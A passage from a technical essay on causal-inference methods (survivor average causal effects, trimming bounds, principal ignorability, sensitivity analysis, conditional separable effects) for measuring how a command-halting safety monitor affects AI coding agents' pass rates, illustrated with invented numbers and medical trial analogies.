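E[Y(1) − Y(0) | R = 1] = E[μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) | R = 1] + E[Y(1) − μ₁(x) | R = 1] − E[Y(0) − μ₀(x) | R = 1].

The first part is the average effect of access, with more weight on tasks where the agent looks up skills more often. The second is how much better the selected runs did than an average run with access on the same task. The third is how much better their partners without access did than an average run without access on that task, and it is zero if the runs are independent.

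Zhang illustrates this with a module that does nothing. Each run succeeds if a fair coin lands heads, and the agent looks up a skill exactly when that coin lands heads.

| Coupling | Effect of access | Luck of the run with access | Luck of its partner | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coins | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One shared coin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Independent runs make a useless module look as if it raises success by 50 percentage points.

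Completion can play the same role as the lookup. Suppose a monitor halts every run whose coin lands tails and changes nothing else. All finished runs pass with the monitor, compared with half without it. The SACE for independent runs is +50 points. With a shared coin it is zero, because the monitor changes nothing in the runs that finish either way. The +50 is accurate for two fresh attempts that both finish, but reporting it as an improvement in how the agent writes code would be wrong. The gain on hard tasks in the coding example could arise the same way.

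### Why a shared seed may not share luck

A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers a program draws. To choose a token, the software gives each possible token a slice of the range from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, draws a number in that range, and picks the token whose slice contains it. Runs with the same seed can draw the same number and still choose different tokens, because any feedback from the monitor changes the model's input, which changes the token probabilities.

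Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% in one run, and 40%, 30% and 30% in the other. The slice for B runs from 0.5 to 0.8 in the first run and from 0.4 to 0.7 in the second, so the two slices overlap by 0.2. The overlaps for all three tokens add up to 0.8, so the runs agree on 80% of draws. The best possible coupling would make them agree on 90%, the sum of each token's smaller probability (40 + 30 + 20).

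*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) derives the general formula. In a simulation with 32 possible tokens, two distributions that could agree at most 82% of the time agreed only 41% of the time under shared draws. The distributions were artificial, and the gap depends heavily on the number of tokens and how the distributions differ. The best coupling also needs both runs' probabilities at the time of each draw, which takes extra computation.

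For ordinary averages, the coupling between runs affects only the precision of the estimate. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that sharing randomness between models can lead to the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. But when people or models judge pairs of answers, the ranking of three or more models can depend on whether their randomness is shared or independent, even with unlimited data. The survivor average causal effect (SACE) also depends on the coupling, because the coupling determines which runs finish both with and without the intervention.

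Many evaluators also can't control all the randomness. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a graphics processor returns identical results when it repeats the same matrix multiplication. But a server groups requests differently depending on its load, which slightly changes the arithmetic. In a Thinking Machines test that Mahale recounts, 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero included 80 different texts. When the test used software designed to give the same result for any grouping, all 1,000 completions were identical.

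*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that resending identical requests with the same seed reproduced none of four calls on a model hosted by a third party, but all 34 on a model the researchers served themselves. The third-party sample is tiny, but it shows why an evaluator should check that a seed reproduces calls before relying on it.

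### Branching from a saved state

With branching, the software saves the agent's conversation and working environment partway through a run, then continues from that point with and without the intervention. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study a refresh, an intervention in which the agent observes its surroundings again.

The agent, based on Qwen3-14B, carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. A quarter of the way through each task, the software showed the agent either a correct observation or a faulty one, such as the view from two actions earlier. Either immediately or after one, two or four more actions, the software split the run into two branches and applied a refresh in only one. A "rescue" is a task that succeeds only with the refresh, and a "harm" is one that succeeds only without it.

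The main cohort had 106 tasks. With correct observations, refreshing rescued 2 tasks and harmed 6, a net change of −3.8 percentage points. With observations two actions out of date, it changed the results of 27 tasks, rescuing 17 and harming 10, a net gain of 6.6 points. Both confidence intervals include zero. In a separate cohort of 100 tasks, the corresponding net changes were 0 and +4 points. The average change therefore doesn't show how many tasks had different results after refreshing.

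Xiao and colleagues also looked at tasks that the agent completed successfully without intervention, 93 in the main cohort and 89 in the other. They used the 93 to train a rule for deciding when to refresh, then tested it on 75 new tasks under four observation conditions, or 300 episodes. Success rose from 70.33% to 73.33%, with 11 rescues and 2 harms (95% interval for the gain: 0.67 to 5.67 points). A simpler rule, which refreshed whenever something looked wrong and did so about as often, gained 2 points. The difference between the two rules could be due to chance.

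Every run in this experiment has an outcome of success or failure, so its rescues and harms are not the groups used to define the SACE. But the same design can reveal those groups, which are not observed in medicine, because an evaluator who branches a run sees both continuations and can list the pairs in which both finish.

The ReVerPi experiment on shortened histories already contains such a list, the 15 pairs in which both continuations answered. The continuations tied on correct answers in those pairs, which is in effect an estimated SACE of zero for those saved states, though the study did not present it that way and the sample is very small.

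Branching also changes the population, because runs that end before the branch point never enter the comparison. The effect excludes anything the monitor did before that point. Zhang notes that a shared beginning preserves the original comparison only if it leaves each arm's distribution of results unchanged. Branching at the monitor's first intervention would meet this condition if the monitor had no influence before then, but not if it slowed the agent from the first command.

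Two continuations branched from the same point can still differ by chance. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) measured how much recovery time a checkpoint saves a coding agent after a crash. Their software could not set the model's seed, so they repeated each pair of branches. In 5 of 24 cases, the sign of the difference between branches was unstable, and they added a third repetition.

With several continuations per setting, an evaluator can estimate completion rates and mean outcomes for each saved state, then use the SACE formula with x as the state instead of the task. This accounts for chance variation before the branch but not after it.

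Control branches, which continue twice without any intervention, measure how much of an apparent effect is noise. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) added them to an experiment in which a different model took over coding runs partway through. At temperature zero, 90–96% of the controls diverged from the original run for one model and about half did for another, which differed in both size and the numerical format used to run it. None of 359 control branches changed whether the issue was solved, but this is weak reassurance because the original runs solved at most 3% of issues. Xiao and colleagues assume deterministic replay when they count rescues and harms, so any variation of this kind would lead them to count some chance differences as effects.

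The environment must also return to the same state. Gonuguntla rebuilt it by repeating the recorded commands, and in 707 of 708 branches the commands' return codes exactly matched the original's. Errors in restoring a saved copy can be harder to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states in an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, with a fixed program in place of a model. Five restored copies of each state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 states at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 states at a 20% rate. The saved files did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that position too, every copy matched the original. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the error, and so would checking final grades, which never differed because the program kept retrying failed calls.

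## Bounding and estimating the survivor average causal effect

The true SACE in the coding example is −5 percentage points, but we know this only because the invented table of hidden groups shows how every task would end under both settings. A real evaluator would have only the counts from the two arms. We again assume that each task has one fixed result under each setting.

Among runs that finish without the monitor, the pass rate is a weighted average over two strata:

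66.7% = w × a + (1 − w) × b.

In this equation, a is the pass rate of always-completers, b is the pass rate of tasks that finish only without the monitor, and w is the always-completers' share of the finished runs. More runs would make the 66.7% estimate more precise, but many combinations of w, a and b produce the same figure. The 75% pass rate among monitored runs may also be an average over two strata. An evaluator needs an assumption about completion to find w, and usually another about outcomes to separate a from b.

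### Monotonicity

For a monitor, monotonicity means that S(1) ≤ S(0) for every task. The usual assumption in medical papers is the reverse, that a treatment never causes a death.

If the monitor never causes a run to finish, all 600 monitored runs that finish are always-completers, so their pass rate with the monitor is 75% and w = 60/90 = 2/3. The only unknown left in the SACE is a, the always-completers' pass rate without the monitor.

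Medical researchers often doubt monotonicity. Wang, Zhou and Richardson (2016), in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death*, point out that a trial would typically be unethical if doctors already believed one treatment was better for survival. Yang and Ding (2018), in *Using Survival Information in Truncation by Death Problems Without the Monotonicity Assumption*, discuss a prostate cancer trial of two active drug combinations. Patients lived longer on average with one, but some may have lived longer with the other.

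An evaluator can judge whether monotonicity is plausible by examining how the monitor works. If the monitor only halts runs, monotonicity holds when the two runs in a pair are identical up to any halt. But such a monitor doesn't change the code in runs that finish, so the SACE is zero and there is nothing to estimate. For the SACE to be nonzero, the monitor must change what the agent does, and that change could also let a run finish that otherwise would not. Monotonicity is still plausible if the monitor only adds a delay before each command, since delays rarely help an agent finish. It is doubtful if the monitor explains its objections to the agent, because the feedback may steer some agents away from an approach that would have failed. Pairing independent runs can violate monotonicity even if the monitor only halts runs.

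Data can contradict monotonicity but not confirm it. Ding and Lu (2016) note in *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* that overall completion rates contradict it only if they move in the wrong direction. In *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests*, Samii, Wang and Zhou (2025) describe a finer check that compares completion rates separately for different kinds of units. They applied it to an experiment that invited 986 Americans to chat online with a supporter of the other party. Of the people told about their partner's party in advance, 45.2% completed the study, compared with 39.5% of the others. Although these overall rates are consistent with monotonicity, the check indicated that the information made some kinds of people more likely to finish and others less likely.

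The monitor in the coding example passes this check because it lowers completion on both easy and hard tasks. But passing is weak evidence, because the counts would be the same whether the monitor stopped 250 hard tasks and rescued none or stopped 260 and rescued 10 others.

When the check fails, Samii and colleagues replace monotonicity with a conditional version. The direction may differ between kinds of units, but it must be the same for all units of one kind. *Implementing the principal stratum strategy for intercurrent events with survival outcomes* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "stochastic monotonicity", which requires only that the event be more probable in one arm. This doesn't rule out any stratum, so it doesn't justify treating every monitored run that finishes as an always-completer.

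### Trimming bounds

Monotonicity alone gives a range for the SACE. Without the monitor, 900 runs finish and 600 of them pass. The evaluator knows that 600 of the 900 finished runs are always-completers, but not which ones.

- If every passing run is an always-completer, their pass rate is 600/600 = 100%.
- If all 300 other runs pass, only 300 passes remain for the always-completers, and their pass rate is 300/600 = 50%.

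Subtracting each rate from 75% puts the SACE between −25 and +25 points.

Junni Zhang and Rubin derived bounds of this kind in 2003. The economist David Lee developed the version that assumes monotonicity in 2009, and economists call it "Lee bounds" or "trimming bounds". The second name comes from outcomes with many possible values. If the code received a rating from 0 to 100, the evaluator would sort the 900 ratings, trim off the lowest 300 and average the rest to get the highest possible mean for always-completers. Trimming off the highest 300 gives the lowest possible mean. For an outcome between 0 and 1 with mean m among the finished runs, Chen, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Beyond principal ignorability*, write the limits that follow from the mean alone as

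lower limit = max{0, 1 − (1 − m)/w}, upper limit = min{1, m/w}.

With m = w = 2/3, these are the 50% and 100% above. For pass/fail outcomes, the formula and trimming always give the same range, but for ratings, trimming can give a narrower one because it uses the whole distribution.

Both bounds are sharp, which means that the data and the assumptions are compatible with either extreme. A narrower range requires more information, such as the difficulty of each task:

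| Tasks | Finished without monitor | Always-completers among them | Passes without monitor | Always-completers' passes without monitor | Their passes with monitor | SACE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 450 | 450 | 400 to 450 | 380 | −15.6 to −4.4 |
| Hard | 400 | 150 | 150 | 0 to 150 | 70 | −53.3 to +46.7 |
| All | 900 | 600 | 600 | 400 to 600 | 450 | −25 to +8.3 |

Computing the bounds separately by task difficulty lowers the upper bound from +25 to +8.3. It also shows that the monitor reduces the pass rate on easy tasks. Only 50 of the 500 easy-task runs that finish are not always-completers, too few for their failures to explain the lower pass rate if the monitor had helped the always-completers. On hard tasks, always-completers are a minority of the finished runs, so the bounds are nearly useless.

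Samii and colleagues extend this approach to many covariates with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. In expectation, the resulting bounds are never wider than the basic ones. How much narrower they are depends on how well the covariates predict completion and the outcome. For agents, useful covariates might include task length, repository size and the task's pass rate in earlier runs.

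Without monotonicity, the evaluator must also consider every possible number of always-completers. Completion rates of 90% and 60% allow between 500 and 600 per 1,000 tasks, and the bounds are widest at 500. In that case, 100 of the tasks completed with the monitor are completed only with it, so the always-completers' pass rate is between 350/500 and 450/500 (70% and 90%) with the monitor, and between 40% and 100% without it. The SACE is therefore between 70 − 100 = −30 and 90 − 40 = +50 points.

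| Does the evaluator assume monotonicity? | Ignoring difficulty | Using difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No | −30 to +50 | −28.3 to +9.6 |
| Yes | −25 to +25 | −25 to +8.3 |

Once the evaluator uses task difficulty, assuming monotonicity adds little. Every easy task finishes without the monitor, so the evaluator already knows that no easy task finishes only because of the monitor.

These ranges don't include sampling error, which widens them at both ends. How the evaluator randomizes also matters. Ferman, Siqueira and Possebom (2026), in *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization*, study experiments that randomize within blocks, such as groups of similar tasks. If the share of runs assigned to the intervention is the same in every block, the bounds are still valid, but the usual standard errors can be too large. If the share differs between blocks, the two arms contain different mixes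 of tasks, and trimming the pooled runs gives invalid bounds. Ferman and colleagues correct this by weighting each run by the inverse of its probability of assignment to its arm before trimming.

### Principal ignorability

To get a single estimate instead of a range, the evaluator has to specify how always-completers differ from the other tasks in the mixture. Principal ignorability is the assumption that they don't differ once the evaluator accounts for measured covariates. In the coding example, this means that without the monitor, always-completers pass as often as other finished tasks of the same difficulty. Ding and Lu apply the assumption to the whole distribution of outcomes. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives a weaker version for averages only, which is enough for the SACE.

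The method uses principal scores, the probabilities that a unit belongs to each stratum given its covariates. Under monotonicity, an estimate takes three steps:

1. Calculate the probability that a finished unmonitored run is an always-completer, by dividing the completion rate with the monitor by the rate without it. This is 90/100 = 0.9 for easy tasks and 30/80 = 0.375 for hard ones.
2. Weight each finished unmonitored run by this probability. The 500 easy runs count as 450, and the 400 hard runs count as 150.
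3. Calculate the weighted pass rate and subtract it from the pass rate of the monitored runs that finish.

The weighted pass rate is

(0.9 × 450 + 0.375 × 150) / (450 + 150) = 461.25/600 ≈ 76.9%,

so the estimated SACE is 75 − 76.9 = −1.9 points.

The first two steps don't use any test results, so an evaluator can settle the weights before looking at the outcomes. The evaluator can also check the weights by comparing the share of easy runs in the two arms. After weighting, 75% of the finished unmonitored runs are easy, the same share as in the monitored arm. With several covariates, a mismatch in any of them would suggest that the model for the principal scores is wrong.

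Zehavi and Nevo reach the same estimate by matching. The evaluator pairs each always-completer in the monitored arm with a similar finished run in the other arm, then averages the differences within pairs. Exact matching on difficulty would also give −1.9 on average. An evaluator with many covariates might prefer matching because it can work without a model of the principal scores. The same formula can also estimate a conditional separable effect, under different assumptions.

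The estimate of −1.9 has the right sign but is less than half the true effect. Principal ignorability holds on easy tasks, where both groups pass 90% of the time without the monitor. It fails on hard tasks, where always-completers pass 50% of the time and the others only 30%, but weighting assigns both groups the average of 37.5%. The evaluator recorded difficulty but not whatever makes some agents more likely both to be halted and to fail, such as confusion about the task. The error is still much smaller than in the completed-run comparison, which gave +8.3.

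A weaker assumption than principal ignorability can determine the sign of the SACE. Zhang and Rubin proposed that always-survivors have outcomes at least as good, on average, as those of other survivors in the same arm. This assumption suits a monitor that tends to halt confused agents. If it holds at each level of difficulty, always-completers pass at least 90% of the time on easy tasks and at least 37.5% on hard ones. Their overall pass rate without the monitor is then at least 76.9%, and the SACE is between −25 and −1.9. The upper bound equals the principal-score estimate and is negative, so the evaluator can conclude that the monitor makes the code worse. But with only 1,000 runs per arm, the upper bound's standard error is about 2 points, so the data would not rule out a SACE of zero.

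Yang and Ding make finer comparisons of this kind using each patient's survival time. For example, patients who would live more than a year on either treatment should be healthier at six months than patients who would die soon after six months on either. They also replace monotonicity with a copula, a model of how the two potential survival times depend on each other, and vary the strength of the dependence. For agents, run length is a less reliable signal, because a run can be short for good or bad reasons.

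### Substitution variables

Wang and colleagues instead use a substitution variable, a characteristic measured in advance that affects which stratum a unit belongs to but is unrelated to the outcome within a stratum. This approach doesn't require always-completers to resemble other tasks.

Suppose that half of the hard tasks come from repositories whose build script includes a command that deletes old files. The monitor often mistakes this command for an attack, but the script has nothing to do with how hard the code is to write. Splitting the hard tasks in each arm by build script might give these counts:

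| Build script | Tasks per arm | Finished without monitor | Finished with monitor | Passed without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes files | 250 | 200 | 50 | 70 (35%) |
| Does not | 250 | 200 | 100 | 80 (40%) |

The calculation again assumes monotonicity:

1. Find the share of always-completers among finished unmonitored runs. It is 50/200 = 25% if the script deletes files and 100/200 = 50% if it doesn't.
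2. Write the pass rate in each row as a mixture, where a and b are now the pass rates of the two strata on hard tasks. This gives 35% = 0.25a + 0.75b and 40% = 0.5a + 0.5b.
3. Solve the two equations, which gives a = 50% and b = 30%.
4. Do the same for easy tasks. If the result there is 90%, the always-completers' overall pass rate without the monitor is (0.9 × 450 + 0.5 × 150)/600 = 80%, and the SACE is 75 − 80 = −5 points.

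The method recovers the true effect because it uses the difference between the rows. When the share of always-completers rises from 25% to 50%, the pass rate rises by 5 points. Extending the line to a share of 100% adds another 10 points, which gives a pass rate of 50%.

This extrapolation magnifies chance errors. With 200 finished runs in each row, the 50% estimate has a standard error of about 12 points, even if the evaluator knows the shares exactly. If the build script had no effect on halting, the two equations would have the same coefficients and would not determine a and b. A variable with three or more values gives more equations than unknowns, which allows a partial test of the assumptions.

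A more serious problem is that a and b must be the same in both rows. Even if the build script is unrelated to the agent's confusion across all hard tasks, the two may be related among always-completers. When a script looks suspicious to the monitor, the run may finish only if the agent does nothing else suspicious. Always-completers with that script would then be less confused than the others and pass more often. Assigning scripts at random would not prevent this, because the relationship arises within the stratum.

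Wang and colleagues warn that the assumption is questionable unless the measured covariates include all common causes of survival and the outcome. The covariates meet this condition in their simplest model, but then principal ignorability also holds and weighting would be enough. A substitution variable is therefore most useful in intermediate cases, such as the numerical example above, where the strata differ in unmeasured ways that are unrelated to the variable.

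They also offer a version in which the variable may affect the outcome, provided its effect is the same in both strata and both arms. In the coding example, the evaluator could estimate the build script's effect on the code from the monitored arm, since every run that finishes there is an always-completer. The evaluator could then subtract it from the unmonitored results before solving the equations.

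### Sensitivity analysis

No experiment of this kind can prove principal ignorability, so Ding and Lu argue that estimates that rely on it should always come with a sensitivity analysis. The analysis replaces the assumption with a number that measures how badly the assumption fails, and shows how the estimate changes with that number.

Zehavi and Nevo use the ratio of the two strata's average outcomes. In the coding example, let α be the pass rate of hard tasks that finish only without the monitor, divided by the pass rate of hard always-completers. With w as the always-completers' share and m as the pass rate among finished unmonitored hard tasks, the always-completers' pass rate is

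m / (w + α(1 − w)).

The table varies α on hard tasks and keeps principal ignorability on easy ones.

| α on hard tasks | Hard always-completers' pass rate without monitor | SACE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 30% | 0 |
| 1 (principal ignorability) | 37.5% | −1.9 |
| 0.8 | 42.9% | −3.2 |
| 0.6 (the true value) | 50% | −5.0 |
| 0.4 | 60% | −7.5 |
| 0 | 100% | −17.5 |

The estimated harm disappears only if the hard tasks that the monitor halts would otherwise have passed at least 1.4 times as often as those it lets finish. An evaluator who believes the monitor mostly halts confused agents can dismiss that possibility and report a loss of 1.9 points or more. The evaluator could also run the monitor over the logs of unmonitored runs and compare the pass rate of the runs it would have halted with that of the rest. This gives only a rough value of α, because the monitor did not influence those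 runs.

Applying one ratio to all tasks, as Zehavi and Nevo do, can create new errors. Using a ratio of 0.6 for easy tasks too would give a SACE of −7.8, which is wrong because the two groups of easy tasks pass equally often.

Chen and colleagues relate the gap between strata to an unmeasured trait, such as confusion. Let R₁ be the largest factor by which any level of the trait is more common in one stratum than in the other, and let R₂ be the ratio of the highest to the lowest average outcome across levels of the trait. The strata's average outcomes can then differ by at most a factor of

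R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1).

If R₁ and R₂ were equal, each would have to be about 2.1 to reach the factor of 1.4 that would erase the estimated harm. An evaluator can use this value to judge whether a particular trait could plausibly change the conclusion.

The same paper relaxes monotonicity with an odds ratio, θ, that describes how completion with and without the monitor pair up:

θ = p(both) × p(neither) / [p(only on) × p(only off)].

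When θ = 1, the two results are independent given the covariates, and monotonicity holds in the limit as θ goes to infinity. If principal ignorability holds in both arms, the estimated SACE moves from −2.5 points at θ = 1 to −1.9 under monotonicity. Even the pairing with the fewest always-completers (θ = 0 on hard tasks) gives only −4.1. In this example, principal ignorability is the more important assumption.

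Another method sets a limit on how much an evaluator could learn about a run's stratum from its outcome. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (Park, Lu and Yang, 2026) developed it for people who take a treatment only if assigned to it, but always-completers are mixed with other strata in a similar way.

Among the 400 hard runs that finish without the monitor, 150 are always-completers and 250 are not, so the odds of being an always-completer are 0.6. Under principal ignorability, the odds are the same for runs that pass and runs that fail. The method lets the odds for each outcome differ from 0.6 by a factor of up to Λ, so Λ = 2 allows odds from 0.3 to 1.2. In the example's hidden groups, the odds are 75/75 = 1 among passing runs and 75/175 ≈ 0.43 among failing ones. The odds among passing runs differ more from 0.6, by a factor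 of 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, so the bounds contain the true effect when Λ is at least 1/0.6. The following bounds use the same Λ for easy and hard tasks and assume monotonicity.

| Λ | SACE (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 (principal ignorability) | −1.9 |
| 1.35 | −3.9 to 0 |
| 1.67 | −5.5 to +1.2 |
| 3 | −9.8 to +3.9 |
| No limit | −25 to +8.3 |

The bounds therefore run from the principal-score estimate to the trimming bounds, and they reach zero at a fairly small departure from principal ignorability.

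Park and colleagues use the outcome's whole distribution, which gives narrower bounds than using only its average and range when the outcome has many values, as ratings do. In one of their illustrations, the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group of interest makes up half the mixture, and Λ = 5. Their method puts the group's average between 0.33 and 0.67, while using only the average and range puts it between 0.17 and 0.83. Their method doesn't narrow the bounds for pass/fail outcomes, because the average already determines the distribution.

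They applied the method to the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, a 2008 lottery that gave low-income adults a chance to apply for public insurance. Among people who would enroll only if selected, the estimated improvement under principal ignorability was 0.29 points on a mental health scale, smaller than its standard error of 0.32. The bounds included zero once Λ reached 1.05, and at Λ = 1.5 they ran from −2.4 to +3.1. The standard errors of the bounds stayed near 0.32, so most of the added uncertainty came from not knowing who belonged to the group, which a larger study would not have resolved.

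### A simulation of an infant trial

*Outcomes truncated by death in RCTs* (von Felten, Vanetta and colleagues, 2025) tests estimators on simulated trials, where the true effect is known. The simulations are based on a real trial of erythropoietin, a hormone that might help repair brain injuries in very premature infants. In that trial, 19 of 121 infants died before age two, when researchers were to measure their cognitive development.

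Each simulated trial had 500 infants, half of them treated. The treatment changed the cognitive score by −5, 0 or +5 points, and multiplied the odds of survival by 0.5, 1 or 2. This gave nine scenarios, and von Felten and colleagues simulated each one 1,300 times. They generated both potential outcomes for every infant, so they could calculate the SACE directly, and compared three methods:

- Complete-case analysis compares the survivors in the two arms, like the completed-run comparison.
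- Multiple imputation fills in scores for infants who died, based on similar survivors. It targets the effect in a hypothetical world without deaths.
- An estimator that Hayden and colleagues proposed in 2005 weights each survivor by the estimated probability of surviving under the other treatment. Instead of monotonicity, it assumes that survival under one treatment is independent of survival under the other, given the covariates. It also needs a form of principal ignorability in both arms.

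With difficulty as the only covariate, the Hayden estimator gives −2.5 points in the coding example, the same as the formula for independent runs.

The table shows each method's average error in estimating the SACE, in points on the cognitive scale. Gestational age, the length of the pregnancy, was an important predictor of both survival and the score.

| Effect on odds of survival | Complete cases | Hayden, all covariates | Hayden, without gestational age | Imputation, all covariates | Imputation, without gestational age |
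|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | −0.52 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.27 |
| None | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Halved | +0.64 | −0.01 | +0.28 | 0.00 | +0.32 |

The complete-case error was about a tenth of the 5-point effect. When treatment improved survival, more of the frail infants lived to take the test, which made the treatment look worse than it was. The Hayden estimator removed nearly all of this error when it included every relevant covariate. Without gestational age, it still removed more than half. Leaving out head circumference, a weaker predictor, made little difference.

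These results are encouraging for evaluators who measure the main causes of both completion and quality. But the simulation favored the Hayden estimator because von Felten and colleagues drew each infant's survival under the two treatments independently given the covariates, as the estimator assumes. Vansteelandt and Van Lancker have shown that this assumption fails for real patients if the treatment has no effect, since a patient who survives under one treatment would then also survive under the other.

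Von Felten and colleagues discuss a separate study in which Qu and colleagues used a crossover trial. Each patient in such a trial receives both treatments in turn, so Qu and colleagues could observe the same person's results under both. Monotonicity did not hold well in that trial, but the independence assumption seemed reasonable.

The simulation also could not show what happens when the effect that imputation estimates differs from the SACE. The treatment changed every infant's score by the same amount on average, so the effect among always-survivors was nearly the same as the effect in a world without deaths. With a monitor, the two effects could easily differ. If its feedback mainly affected the agents it later halted, the SACE could be close to zero even though the monitor had a large effect on the code those agents were writing.

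## Conditional separable effects and the splitting of an intervention

The survivor average causal effect (SACE) compares the whole monitor with no monitor, so it can't show which part of the monitor makes the code worse. Stensrud and colleagues proposed the conditional separable effect (CSE), which treats an intervention as two parts that someone could set separately. The completion component, A_S, affects whether a run finishes. The outcome component, A_Y, affects the quality of the work but not whether the run finishes. The CSE is the effect of switching on the outcome component while holding the completion component fixed, among units that complete under that setting of the completion component.

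Their main example compares the effects of a new chemotherapy and a standard one on quality of life at the end of the study. Suppose one component of the new drug slows the cancer, while another has little effect on the cancer but damages the lining of the mouth and gut. The CSE would compare the new drug with a modified version that slows the cancer equally well but lacks the second component. It covers patients who would survive on the new drug, and therefore also on the modified one. If their quality of life would be better on the modified version, chemists have a reason to develop it.

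Chemists could also make the modified drug without removing an ingredient, by altering a molecule so that it still kills cancer cells but no longer binds to the brain receptors that cause nausea.

### The nicotine-free cigarette

The idea of splitting a treatment comes from research on direct and indirect effects. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) explains it with an example modeled on Pearl's work. Suppose researchers want to know how smoking affects heart attacks other than by raising blood pressure. Pearl's approach uses a cross-world quantity, the heart attack rate if people smoked but had the blood pressure they would have had as nonsmokers. In general, no experiment can produce this combination.

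But suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins in cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. The cross-world quantity is then the heart attack rate among people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes. Once such cigarettes exist, researchers can give them to a random group of smokers and measure the rate directly. If it differs from the rate they predicted from data on ordinary smokers and nonsmokers, their assumptions were wrong.

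This works only if the components are real things that someone could change separately. Two variables that are both simply defined to equal A would pass some statistical checks automatically, because they never differ in the data, but nobody would know how to run a trial in which they differed.

### A four-arm experiment

Suppose the monitor in the coding example does two things. It places a notice in the agent's context at the start of the run, saying that a monitor reads every command, and it halts runs that look dangerous. Let A_Y = 1 if the notice is present and A_S = 1 if halting is on. The original experiment had both parts off in one arm and both on in the other. A four-arm experiment adds the two mixed settings, again with 1,000 runs in each arm:

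| Arm | Notice (A_Y) | Halting (A_S) | Finished | Passed | Pass rate among finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (monitor off) | 0 | 0 | 900 | 600 | 66.7% |
| Notice only | 1 | 0 | 900 | 540 | 60% |
| Halting only | 0 | 1 | 600 | 480 | 80% |
| Both (monitor on) | 1 | 1 | 600 | 450 | 75% |

The notice-only arm is the log-only mode described earlier, with the notice left in place.

Let Y(a_Y, a_S) be a unit's score when the notice is set to a_Y and halting to a_S, and let S(a_S) be whether it finishes when halting is set to a_S. The effect is

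CSE(a_S) = E[Y(1, a_S) − Y(0, a_S) | S(a_S) = 1].

Stensrud and colleagues write D for the event that truncates the outcome, so their D = 1 means S = 0 here, and their A_D is the completion component A_S.

In the four-arm experiment, the CSE is a simple difference between pass rates:

- With halting on, CSE(1) = 75% − 80% = −5 points.
- With halting off, CSE(0) = 60% − 66.7% = −6.7 points.

The effect has two values because the setting of A_S determines which tasks finish. With halting on, the effect covers 600 tasks, and the notice reduces their passes from 480 to 450. With halting off, another 300 tasks finish. If the notice affects the first 600 tasks in the same way as before, it must reduce passes among the other 300 from 120 to 90, a loss of 10 points. The average over all 900 is then (600 × (−5) + 300 × (−10))/900 = −6.7. The two values could also differ for the same tasks if halting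 changed how the agent responds to the notice.

A developer who will keep halting turned on and is deciding whether to drop the notice needs the −5, while one who wants a monitor that only alerts staff needs the −6.7.

The four arms also show why the composite effect of −15 points has split in two different ways so far. Adding halting first and then the notice takes the pass rate among all runs from 60% to 48% to 45%, so halting accounts for 12 points and the notice for 3. Adding the notice first takes it from 60% to 54% to 45%, so the notice accounts for 6 points and halting for 9. The splits differ because the notice removes 30 passes among the 300 tasks that halting stops, and those passes are already lost if halting is on.

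An evaluator can observe the group behind each CSE, unlike the always-completers. The group for CSE(1) consists of every run that finishes with halting on, whether or not the agent received the notice. But a developer can't list its members before the runs begin, so the CSE only partly answers the objection that decisions need groups people can identify in advance.

### Conditions on the two parts

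Partial isolation is the condition that the outcome component has no effect on completion, either directly or through something else it changes. If S(a_Y, a_S) is whether a unit finishes under each combination, then

S(1, a_S) = S(0, a_S) for both settings of a_S.

Without this condition, the CSE would compare different groups of runs. Suppose the notice made the agent more careful, so that with halting on, 650 runs finished with the notice and 600 without it. Comparing those finished runs would repeat the mistake of the completed-run comparison on a smaller scale. A later section considers how realistic partial isolation is for a notice that the agent reads.

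The four-arm experiment can show that partial isolation is false. The evaluator compares completion rates with and without the notice at each setting of halting. In the example, the rate is 90% with halting off and 60% with it on, regardless of the notice. Matching rates don't prove partial isolation, because individual effects could cancel in the average, and Robins and colleagues note that no test can reliably rule this out.

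Chance also limits the test. With 1,000 runs per arm and a completion rate near 60%, the difference between two arms has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the evaluator could easily miss a true difference of 4 points. If the notice let 40 more runs finish (4 points) and all 40 failed the hidden tests, the pass rate with both parts on would be 450/640, or 70.3%, and the apparent effect would be −9.7 points instead of −5.

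The modified treatment assumption holds if setting both parts of the intervention to 1 gives the same completion and outcomes as the original monitor, and setting both to 0 gives the same results as no monitor. It would fail if the original monitor also did something that neither part includes, such as pausing before each command. Stensrud and colleagues suggest checking this with a six-arm experiment that includes the four combinations of the parts, the original treatment and the original control. If 450 of 600 finished runs passed with the original monitor but 470 of 600 with the notice and halting together, the evaluator would suspect a missing part. The four-arm experiment would still measure the effect of the notice, but its results would not fully explain the effect of the original monitor.

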